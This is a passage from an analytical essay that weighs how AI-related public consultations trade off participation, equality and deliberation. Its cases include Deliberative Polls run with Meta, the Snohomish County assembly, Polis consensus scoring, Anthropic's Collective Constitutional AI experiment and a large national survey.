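The same disagreement appears in earlier work on deliberative democracy. Landemore, in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, traces it to two philosophers, Joshua Cohen and Jürgen Habermas. In 1989 Cohen described a society whose members, as equals, justify its rules to one another through public argument. His model resembled a seminar or a jury room enlarged to the size of a country, and he did not mention representatives who would argue on everyone else's behalf.

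Habermas thought this was impossible in a large society and, on Landemore's reading, undesirable too, because politics would take over the rest of social life. He divided the work between two tracks. Parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate under formal rules and make the decisions. Everyone else talks freely, as people did in the coffee houses of eighteenth-century France, and this talk produces the ideas and sets the agenda. Parties, the media and public opinion act as sluices, letting some of those ideas through to the institutions.

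Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, doubts that unregulated talk produces a fair agenda, since the powerful dominate it and some people are never heard. When Habermas's two tracks diverge, she argues, public anger breaks out, as in the Brexit vote or France's Yellow Vest protests. In Fishkin's terms, Habermas assigns participation to one track and deliberation to the other, and Landemore concludes that he returns to the original dilemma. She is equally critical of Lafont's reliance on courts, where only an appointed few deliberate.

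Her own answer to the question in her title is yes, provided democrats give up the ideal of everyone deliberating with everyone. She works through what that ideal would require in France. The population of 67 million would fill 134,000 assemblies of 500, and organisers would reshuffle the members until everybody had met everybody else. Even if no two people ever met twice, this would take about 134,000 rounds, or nearly 2,600 years at one round a week.

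Landemore would accept much lower participation, suggesting 10 to 15 per cent of the population. She reasons that referendums can be legitimate when only half the electorate votes, and that the threshold for deliberation can be lower because it is more demanding than voting. Her range is still well above the roughly 1.5 per cent who joined France's Great National Debate in 2019. In France, it would mean between 13,400 and 20,100 assemblies of 500 people chosen by lot. AI could moderate the discussions, translate, check facts and sort the arguments. It could also alert assemblies when they began repeating themselves, and carry promising ideas from one to another. Landemore warns that it might spread ugly ideas in the same way, and proposes an ethics committee to watch for them.

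The comparison with voting is weaker than it looks, because people who skip a referendum could have voted, whereas people not drawn in the lottery had no choice. Landemore recognises this and suggests that automatic entry into the lottery could replace the right to turn up. But Fishkin counts an equal chance of selection under political equality, not mass participation. Her plan comes much closer to mass participation than a single minipublic does, but it still leaves out 85 to 90 per cent of the population, so it meets that principle only by a weaker standard.

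She also considers a different stopping point, when the assemblies have heard a wide enough range of views. On some questions a few hundred people might reach that point, and then legitimacy would be the only argument for involving millions.

### Can different bodies supply different principles?

Another response is to divide the three goals among several institutions. In the round table *The Contours of Participatory Democracy in the 21st Century* (Lafont, Mansbridge and Warren 2021), the political theorist Mark Warren describes minipublics as rather poor at participation but good at other things, such as representing the considered views of ordinary people. He wants an "ecology of institutions" in which each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. A minipublic might provide deliberation, and a referendum might provide equal votes and mass participation.

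Ireland did something like this with abortion. Landemore reports that about two-thirds of a citizens' assembly voted to change the law, and about two-thirds of voters did the same in the 2018 referendum. The process as a whole included all three principles, but most of the people who decided the question had not deliberated in the assembly. The matching percentages don't show how many voters had weighed the assembly's reasons and how many would have voted that way regardless.

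The systemic view depends on how well the bodies connect. Fishkin found the link weak in his own field, where watching a Deliberative Poll on television has at best a small effect on how people see their own part in politics and does little to make them deliberate or learn more. A link can also spread support for a proposal without deliberation. Lafont imagines a proposal that would win 65 per cent of a popular vote but wins 80 per cent after people with no opinion of their own back it merely because a minipublic did. The result looks like overwhelming public support, although the extra voters had not considered the proposal themselves.

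A country could run an excellent minipublic that nobody hears about, then hold a referendum in which few voters have studied the question. Each principle would be met somewhere in the system, but the trilemma would remain. If voters do consider the minipublic's arguments and test them against their own views, the system comes much closer to a solution, but then the voters are deliberating too. The systemic view is most convincing as a way of dividing up work that no public has time to do in full. For any particular decision, it requires only that each principle be satisfied for somebody, rather than all three for the same people.

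### Five dimensions of scaling

In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, published by DemocracyNext, McKinney and Chwalisz (2025) question the goal of involving ever more people. They complain that deliberation "at scale" usually just means more participants, and they distinguish five things that could grow. The last column of the table compares each with Fishkin's principles.

| Dimension | What grows | Bearing on the trilemma |
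|---|---|---|
| Scaling out | The number of people in one process | More participation |
| Scaling up | The level of government, up to the global | A larger population to include |
| Scaling across | The number of processes | More people take part in something |
| Scaling deep | The influence on decisions and public debate | None directly |
| Scaling in | The quality of the discussion | Better deliberation |

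The list helps identify which kind of scaling an AI tool provides. The software that DemocracyNext plans to build to help a town hall organise an assembly scales across, while an automated facilitator that runs thousands of groups scales out. The list also covers whether a process has any effect, which Fishkin's three principles leave aside, so a process can satisfy all three without changing anything.

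But it doesn't remove the conflict. McKinney and Chwalisz worry that using AI to scale out could weaken deliberation, because trust takes time and often grows between sessions, over coffee or on the walk to the next venue. They don't oppose trying, and they ask researchers to study how the dimensions trade off against each other. Where scaling out makes it harder to scale in, participation and deliberation conflict, as Fishkin expects.

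Scaling across is the most interesting way around the trilemma. In a country of 50 million adults, 2,000 panels of 500 people a year would give everyone one turn in 50 years, if nobody served twice. That is about 38 panels a week and a million people a year, far fewer than Deliberation Day would need. Over a lifetime, participation would be even wider than on the Athenian Council. But nearly everyone would still be left out of the deliberation on any given question, and someone who sat on a transport panel twenty years ago has only weakly consented to this year's rules on AI.

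## What do small deliberative samples on AI gain and give up?

Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run a series of Deliberative Polls on AI, most of them with Meta. These polls are designed for political equality and deliberation, not mass participation, so they leave nearly everyone out. The first to involve several companies took place in November 2025, when Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft asked the public about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

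### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the forum's 503 participants as nationally representative samples of the United States and India. The outside reviewers who vetted the briefing materials included two technology policy non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers also sat on the expert panels that took participants' questions. The small groups met by video on Stanford's own platform, where software does most of the moderating.

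Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions: how people should use agents, and where users see the most value in them. The second question is at least partly market research.

Participants were happy to let agents handle repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to the local culture, as long as the agents ask users about their norms instead of guessing from location or language.

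Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages or mentions a control group, so they don't show how much the discussions changed anyone's mind. An ordinary poll might well have produced most of the same list. The preference for being asked about norms is the most useful finding, because a developer can use it to choose between two plausible designs.

### How far did opinions move?

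Meta and Stanford held another forum in the same month, on AI glasses and other wearable devices, and published figures for participants' answers before and after it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports 550 participants, 300 from the United States and 250 from India, although the detailed American report lists 319 Americans. The table shows how the Americans' answers changed.

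| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Glasses record only when the user directs them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Workplaces and schools set the rules on their premises | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
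| No rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |

Opposition to glasses that record on their own rose by 18 points, far more than the margin of error of about 5.5 points for a sample of 319. The share with no opinion fell by 9.4 points and the share in the middle by 6.4, while support fell by only 2.2. On this question, deliberation seems mainly to have helped undecided people make up their minds. That is a gain over an ordinary survey, which would only have recorded their indecision.

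*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 forum in which Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. Participants spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, including whether chatbots should use emotional cues and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 points in all four countries.

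Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports the same result from Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents, which involved nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Including the American wearables sample, all ten national samples showed a rise, from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. People may become less afraid of a technology once they understand it. An event that a technology company helps to organise might also put its products in a good light, even with outsiders vetting the briefings. The results on glasses count against this second explanation, since Meta sells smart glasses and participants turned firmly against letting the glasses record without instructions.

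Taking part also changed what people did. Among the Americans in the 2023 forum, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent between the two surveys. By the end, the sample had more experience of chatbots than the public it was supposed to represent, which illustrates Lafont's worry about the mirror and the filter.

Considered opinions about AI can also go out of date quickly. In 2023, 54.4 per cent of the American sample thought after deliberating that AI had a positive impact, but in 2025 only 47.2 per cent of a new sample did. The two groups discussed different products, so some of the difference may come from the topic. Still, a company that relies on the 2023 result should probably ask again.

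### Two hours or forty?

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports how long people spent in the small groups. For the six-company forum, it lists 535 people and 903 participant-hours, or about 1.7 hours each. This count is higher than the published 503 because it includes everyone the organisers assigned to at least one room. Published reports usually count only people who completed the surveys both before and after, since measuring a change of opinion requires two answers. The 32 missing people are only 6 per cent of the total, but they may have been the least engaged, in which case the published results slightly over-represent people who liked the event.

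The rooms were scheduled to meet for a total of 88 hours. Even if somebody had spoken during every minute, each participant would have spoken for an average of ten minutes. Participants also learned from the expert sessions and the reading. At the wearables forum, 56.5 per cent of the Americans also used a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing materials.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, consulted far fewer people for far longer when it wanted advice on its own use of AI. The organiser, a non-profit called Civic Genius, posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and drew a representative group of 40, as described in National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The group met over three weekends in May and June 2026. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company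 whose co-founder spoke to the assembly. That is $12.50 an hour, less than Washington state's minimum wage. Of the 40 people drawn, 32 came on the first day and 29 finished.

New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the collective work at more than 1,000 hours. At 40 hours each, the 29 people who finished account for 1,160 hours alone. Dividing 1,000 hours by the 40 people selected gives about 25 hours each, which understates the time the finishers spent.

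The table compares the exercises, including Stanford's October 2025 deliberation on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Participants discussed the use of these algorithms in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of companies that build or use them.

| Exercise | People | Participant-hours | Hours per person |
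|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, generative AI, 2023 | 1,602 | 3,243 | 2.0 |
| Meta, AI agents, 2024 | 911 | 1,851 | 2.0 |
| Colorado AI law, 2025 | 186 | 364 | 2.0 |
| Six companies, AI agents, 2025 | 535 | 903 | 1.7 |
| Meta, wearables, 2025 | 600 | 1,018 | 1.7 |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 | about 1,160 | about 40 |

The Snohomish figure includes talks, exercises and voting, whereas the Stanford figures cover only time in the small groups, so the gap in discussion time is smaller than the table shows. In total, the six companies and the county used roughly the same number of participant-hours, but the companies spread theirs over about 18 times as many people.

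In a Deliberative Poll, people judge proposals that somebody else has written. The longer format let the Snohomish members write their own, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports. They reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used and were surprised to find one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. They also acted out a call about a heart attack in which an automated operator failed to detect how serious it was. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others wanted a limit closer to 5. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "just stop everything", came to see the value of AI translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, began to give more weight to its social effects.

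The assembly passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80 per cent support. Members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, people to make all final decisions, and a new board to oversee the county's systems. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees rather than to replace whole departments failed with 79 per cent support. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 it needed.

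A different draw of residents could easily have produced that extra vote. Even a random sample of 29 has a margin of error of about 18 points. The Colorado exercise had the same problem to a lesser degree. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* counts 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, which gives margins of about 7 and 14 points. The margin is larger for the Coloradans, who would live under the law. Gelauff and colleagues list 186 people in the rooms, fewer than Stanford's published total, and incomplete surveys can't explain why the count of people in the rooms is the lower one.

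### Who accepts the invitation?

The 2023 forum has the best record of how a national sample shrinks. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people who had already chosen to join its panel, and 5,476 of them, about a third, said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (39 per cent) took part. Multiplied together, the two rates imply that only about 13 per cent of the people interviewed were both interested and willing to turn up.

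YouGov then weighted the results by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative", based on a comparison of their attitudes with the control group's. But the controls had also said they were interested, so this comparison can't show how participants differed from the two-thirds who weren't. It is a better test of how the event changed people's opinions, but still an imperfect one, because 61 per cent of the people invited to deliberate dropped out, compared with 26 per cent of the controls.

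In Snohomish, too, the lottery could draw only from residents who had answered the letter. Many members arrived with strong opinions. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, told KNKX that she joined because she was "very against AI". A lottery among volunteers can match the county's mix of ages, genders and races but still leaves out people who don't care enough about AI to reply.

The organisers tried to reach people whom public meetings usually miss. They provided childcare and hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social services and care providers, partly to find people without a permanent address. A facilitator who used to run consultations for a nearby city said that older, retired homeowners tended to dominate them. The assembly did well by comparison, although it fell short of full equality.

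Meeting online makes it easier for carers to attend, but Gelauff and colleagues mention that it is harder for people who struggle with the technology or have no quiet room at home. They also think attendance is less reliable because online sessions require little commitment and are easy to skip.

### Who does the talking?

Giving everyone an equal chance of being selected doesn't guarantee that participants will speak equally. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans in 116 groups at a May 2021 event on the Stanford platform. On the first day, the average participant spoke for about three and a half minutes, but some said nothing and one spoke for almost 18 minutes. On the second day, the longest total was nearly 27 minutes. The groups had about ten members, so anyone who spoke for that long used a large part of the group's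 time.

People who spoke longer also made more reasoned arguments, with a correlation of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Critics such as the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young have long argued that deliberation rewards a formal way of speaking that comes more easily to privileged people. Kim's data give this only slight support, because the longest speakers used barely more formal language than the rest. But software judged formality by the kinds of words people used, which is a crude measure. About three-quarters of the participants also had or were studying for at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample was poorly suited to showing whether less educated people hold back.

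Talking a lot is also different from changing other people's minds. *Deliberative Distortions?* describes domination as a shift in participants' attitudes towards those of the men, the better educated and the better off in their group. Kim reviews earlier research that gives some cause for concern. Jurors of colour changed their minds more often than white jurors did, and in an unstructured public consultation in sub-Saharan Africa, well-educated group leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. Neither setting had the turn-taking rules or confidential final survey of a Deliberative Poll.

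Meta's 2023 forum offers a partial test of whether more experienced participants dominate deliberation. About 60 per cent of participants had used ChatGPT and might have been expected to lead the rest. Users and non-users started with somewhat different views, and the gaps generally narrowed as both groups changed their views. If users had dominated, nearly all the change should have been among non-users. This is mildly reassuring about experience with chatbots, but differences in class, race and gender could still let some participants dominate.

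Participants also have less power than the organisers, who decide what to discuss. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and all four have many Meta users. In Snohomish, Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental cost of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix. An online group with two short meetings and a fixed agenda would have had much less chance to add its own recommendations.

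### What does everyone else get?

India and the United States have roughly 1.25 billion adults between them, so the six-company forum included about one in 2.5 million. Snohomish County has more than 870,000 residents, and the 29 people who completed its assembly were about one in 30,000. Although this was the smallest group, it included a share of its public some 80 times larger, because the county is small. Neither comes close to mass participation, but a local government could repeat its assembly often enough for residents to know somebody who had served, while a company with users in dozens of countries could not.

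Publicity might spread some of the benefit. The Snohomish assembly had local press coverage, a formal presentation to the county council and a public webinar in November 2026. KNKX's reporting on local officials' use of ChatGPT had helped prompt the assembly, so some residents already knew about the issue. But learning that an assembly met and what it recommended is very different from weighing the arguments oneself. Gelauff and colleagues want to extend structured discussion well beyond representative samples, but say its benefits at that scale still need testing.

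Using control groups in Deliberative Polls means assuming that the event doesn't affect outsiders. If news of a forum made the wider public think harder, the control group would change too, and the forum would appear to have had less effect on its participants, even though it had encouraged mass deliberation.

For most people, then, any benefit has to come through the decision. Snohomish's council passed a resolution supporting the assembly before it met and recognised its work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councillors have said they will consider turning the recommendations into law, and residents can vote them out if they don't. The six companies made no comparable commitment in Stanford's announcement. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta's vice-president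 for AI policy praised the collaboration, but neither named anything that would change. Users who were not among the 503 have no vote on what the companies do next.

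## What do large crowds voting on short statements gain and give up?

A consultation can include far more people if they only have to click, because they don't need a hotel room or a free weekend to take part. The best-known software for this is Polis, which the Computational Democracy Project, an American non-profit, gives away free. It became famous in Taiwan, where the government used it in a consultation on how to regulate Uber. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations. In the largest, the German left-wing movement Aufstehen asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 people took part.

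### How Polis works

An organiser posts a question and some opening statements, usually a couple of dozen. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, which the organiser can accept or reject, but they can't reply to anyone else's. If somebody writes that a chatbot should never give its opinion on abortion, other participants can vote on the statement but can't ask why or object that the rule would frustrate a philosophy student.

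The votes form a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most of the grid is empty because hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which participants differ most, and places everyone on a two-dimensional map where people who voted alike are close together. A clustering method divides the map into between two and five opinion groups. The software groups people using only their votes, without analyzing the text of the statements.

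To find statements that appeal to every group, Polis uses a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees:

(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates together. The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes a neutral score of one half in each group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says this scoring is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members unite against it. The table shows how this works with two groups of ten people who all vote.

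| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Total | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 11/12 × 4/12 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 7/12 × 7/12 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 11/12 × 1/12 | 0.08 |

The second statement has fewer supporters than the first but a higher score, because its support is spread evenly.

The formula doesn't account for group size, and *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can produce odd results. Suppose one group has 70 members, the other has 30, and a statement has 60 supporters. If 42 come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, the same share of each, the score is 0.36, leaving out the added 1 and 2. If 30 come from each group, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group doesn't support the statement. Also, when both groups agree at the same rate, one more supporter in the group of 30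 raises the score 2.3 times as much as one more in the group of 70. This unequal weighting may be justified to protect a minority, but it departs from political equality.

The score also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) notes that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data. Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division, since a map that separates young from old could miss a split over religion. They propose scoring each statement against the split produced by every other statement and averaging the results. They find that this method holds up better when many votes are missing.

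Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number of groups in 42 of them. Polis updates its map from the previous one as votes arrive, so the final groups depend partly on the earlier maps. He doesn't claim that his groups are more correct, but he advises organisers to run their own analysis at the end. The number of groups can matter a good deal, since a statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

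### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model uses it to choose between possible responses. If the public wrote the list instead, it could influence the model directly.

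*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the country by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match them by race. The organisers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They did this by asking whether people had read news about it or discussed it with family and friends. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42 per cent hadn't, and the sample represents, at best, Americans who already knew something about the technology.

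The organisers wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators removed those that were repetitive, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, leaving 275. The moderators judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no way of reporting anything.

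Participants cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 each, but dividing the total by 1,002 participants gives 38. Their map of opinion groups shows 1,094 people, which would explain most of the difference. With either average, the average participant voted on no more than about one in seven of the 275 statements.

The software sorted participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. The average consensus score was 0.64. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement could reach that score with 85 per cent support in each group. They chose 95, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that their usual training method would be likely to work. That was sensible engineering, but the number doesn't reflect anything the public said.

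Chance also affected which statements made the list. The average statement received at most 139 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, 85 per cent support has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a statement near the cut-off could easily have ended up on the other side.

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

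Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed almost identically on tests of language understanding (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). Human raters found them about equally helpful and rated the standard model slightly more harmless, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model declined to answer.

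On political questions, however, the public model declined to answer more often, probably because its constitution stressed impartiality. Its answers therefore matched American opinion less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. People can hold political opinions and still want a chatbot not to express them.

Both models were the same size as Claude Instant 1.2, a 2023 model, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment matters now mainly because it used the results of public votes to train a model. It didn't directly test whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

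*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because the consensus score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If a religious minority made up 5 per cent of each opinion group and voted unanimously against a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would still score about 0.90 and pass easily.

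Polis can handle a large crowd, but this exercise involved only a thousand people, the size of an ordinary opinion survey and about one in 260,000 American adults. It achieved rough political equality among people who had heard of generative AI, but gave up mass participation. It also lacked deliberation, which Huang and colleagues suggest adding in future to get "a more reflective public voice". Its main advantage over a survey was that respondents could write some of the questions.

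### Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, used the same software, Polis, in February and March 2025. The county invited anyone who lived, worked or spent time in and around Bowling Green, its main city, to propose ideas for its next 25 years and vote on other people's. The subject wasn't AI, but the exercise gives an idea of how many people an open Polis conversation can attract.

Reports of the turnout range from more than 7,000 residents, in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, to nearly 8,000, in *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped to run the exercise. The organisers' own report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes. The actual number of people may be a little lower, because Polis normally identifies participants by a browser cookie and would count someone twice if they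 voted on both a phone and a laptop.

Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the exercise the largest town hall in American history. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* says about one in ten Bowling Green residents took part, but this divides county-wide participation by the city's population alone. Roughly 5.5 per cent of the county's 143,000 or so people took part. According to the Warren County Clerk's *Cumulative Results Report* (2024), voters in the county cast 57,435 ballots in the previous November's election, about seven times the number of people who took part in the exercise.

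By Fishkin's standard, this consultation wasn't mass participation either, but it included one in 18 people, compared with one in 30,000 for the Snohomish assembly. That is impressive for an unpaid consultation that takes a few minutes.

Nobody can tell how well the 7,890 represented the county, because the organisers stored no demographic data. They did try to reach people who don't usually take part, with visits to churches and mosques, publicity in several languages and the help of more than 100 local volunteers. Anonymity may have encouraged some people to join, but it prevents analysts from comparing participants with the census or giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

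More than half of the 3,940 ideas won agreement from at least 80 per cent of the people who voted on them. Agreement is the usual result on Polis, so this does not by itself show unusual harmony. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

### Who casts the votes?

Every vote counts the same in the raw totals, but some people vote far more than others. Across Gelauff's conversations, the median participant cast 28 votes in the first session, while the least active tenth cast no more than one and the most active tenth cast at least 136. His percentiles imply that the top tenth cast at least 1.7 times as many votes as the entire bottom half. Polis generally excludes people who cast fewer than seven votes from its opinion groups. A quarter of participants cast six or fewer in their first session, and only about 8.5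 per cent ever came back, so most of that quarter had no influence on how the software drew the groups.

Writing is concentrated among even fewer people, as only 16 per cent of participants submitted a statement. Organisers rejected nearly half of all submissions, and the people who wrote them were never told. The Polis software then selects which statements people see, and for much of its history it has favoured those that early voters liked. Gelauff calculates that a statement supported by all of its first ten voters would be 121 times as likely to appear next as one that all ten opposed, if the two were otherwise alike. If the first few people to see a statement choose "pass", it may rarely appear again, so a view can go largely unseen because of who happened to log in first.

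An organiser can make voting more even by keeping the list of statements short. The typical participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements in conversations with few of them (a median of 85), and on 15 per cent in open-ended conversations (a median of 208). But a short list usually means that organisers admit few of the participants' own statements, so everybody votes on the same statements and the organiser has written more of them.

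Self-selection remains the larger problem, and more voters won't solve it. The consensus score partly protects against uneven turnout because it ignores the size of the groups. If twice as many supporters of a new road vote, the share of their group that backs the road stays the same, and so does the score, provided the software still finds the same groups. An organised campaign would therefore find it harder to top this ranking than to win a simple website poll. But the score can't account for the views of people who don't take part.

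### Does voting on other people's statements count as deliberation?

One argument for calling it deliberation is that it exposes participants to other people's opinions. A participant who votes on 28 statements has read up to 28 opinions from other people, perhaps including some that her friends don't hold. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* adds that the map shows participants where they stand and what people in other groups think. A newspaper's letters page offers something similar, though letters usually include reasons.

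The lack of replies also has advantages. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a public conversation in 2022 in which an interviewer asked Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, whether a reply button would turn Polis into Twitter. Megill answered that most people on social media only read, so a small minority writes most of the content, whereas nearly everyone can manage a click. Six years earlier, he had given a different but compatible reason, which concerned data analysis rather than the participants. He said that without replies, the votes form a grid that machines can analyse easily.

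Polis does well on two of Fishkin and Luskin's five conditions for deliberation. Conversations stay civil, because participants can't reply to each other and moderators can remove abuse. Participants also judge statements on their content, because the statements are anonymous. Polis has a mixed record on a third condition, attention to every significant view, because anyone can submit a view but few people may see it.

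Polis fails the other two conditions, which matter most. Statements don't have to rest on accurate facts, and the standard format has no balanced briefing or panel of experts. Polis also doesn't pair arguments with counter-arguments. A participant who disagrees can post an opposing statement, but the software doesn't link it to the original. If statements appeared at random in an open-ended conversation where people vote on 15 per cent of them, someone who saw the original would have only about a 15 per cent chance of seeing the reply.

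The pace leaves little room for reflection. In Gelauff's data, the median first session lasted about four minutes, with eight to nine seconds per vote. People took about 10 per cent longer, or less than a second, when they disagreed with the majority, which may be a faint sign of thought. At this pace, the million votes in Bowling Green would have taken about 2,400 hours in total. Meta's 2023 forum had a fifth as many participants, 1,602, but together their discussions took more time than that. Polis also doesn't survey participants before and after, so its results can't show whether reading other people's statements changes minds.

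A Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one trial. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor that the software had reported consensus among statements with "no substantive connections", and that real consensus comes from talking in person. Connor argues more broadly that Polis and its planned AI features create "illusions of consensus". That phrase goes too far if it means the agreement is imaginary, because people in different groups did click the same button. But they didn't reach that agreement together, and they may not have known it existed.

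Voting on each statement separately also lets people avoid trade-offs. A voter can support a bigger hospital, a new riverfront and lower taxes without choosing between them. In Bowling Green, support for cycling and walking routes became more mixed when projects needed large tax increases, according to BG2050 (2026), the county project that is turning the votes into a plan. The public constitution has the same weakness, because Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to resolve any conflicts, such as between helpfulness and impartiality.

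Polis is therefore closer to a survey whose respondents help to write the questions. One of the Bowling Green organisers told the WKU Herald, a student newspaper, that it was a technology "for survey research". BG2050 says its analysis of the votes "does not replace deliberation" and offers it as a starting point for committees. Those committees will have to weigh the riverfront against the tax bill, and nearly all of the 7,890 people who voted will be absent from those discussions.

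## What do mass surveys and AI-led interviews gain and give up?

Polis lets participants write the questions, but it's usually unclear whom the participants in an open conversation represent. A polling firm can come closer to a representative sample by filling quotas. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans on their hopes and fears about AI. The sample is larger than the largest Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection, and it resembles the country much more closely than a group of volunteers would.

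The polling firm YouGov surveyed people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. It set quotas for age, gender, education and race in every state, then weighted the answers to match the census. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and 500 in the smallest. No state, including California with its 39 million residents, supplied more than 1,902 respondents, so each Californian's answer counts many times as much as a Wyoming resident's in the national figures. This unequal weighting raises the national margin of error to 0.6 points, about what a simple random sample of 27,000 would give, but the design gives Anthropic separate results for each state.

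The survey comes close to political equality, at least among people willing to join a polling panel, and it includes people who never use AI. But it reached only about one in 5,000 Americans of that age, and it involved no deliberation. Respondents picked three hopes from a list of 17 and went through a list of 20 possible harms.

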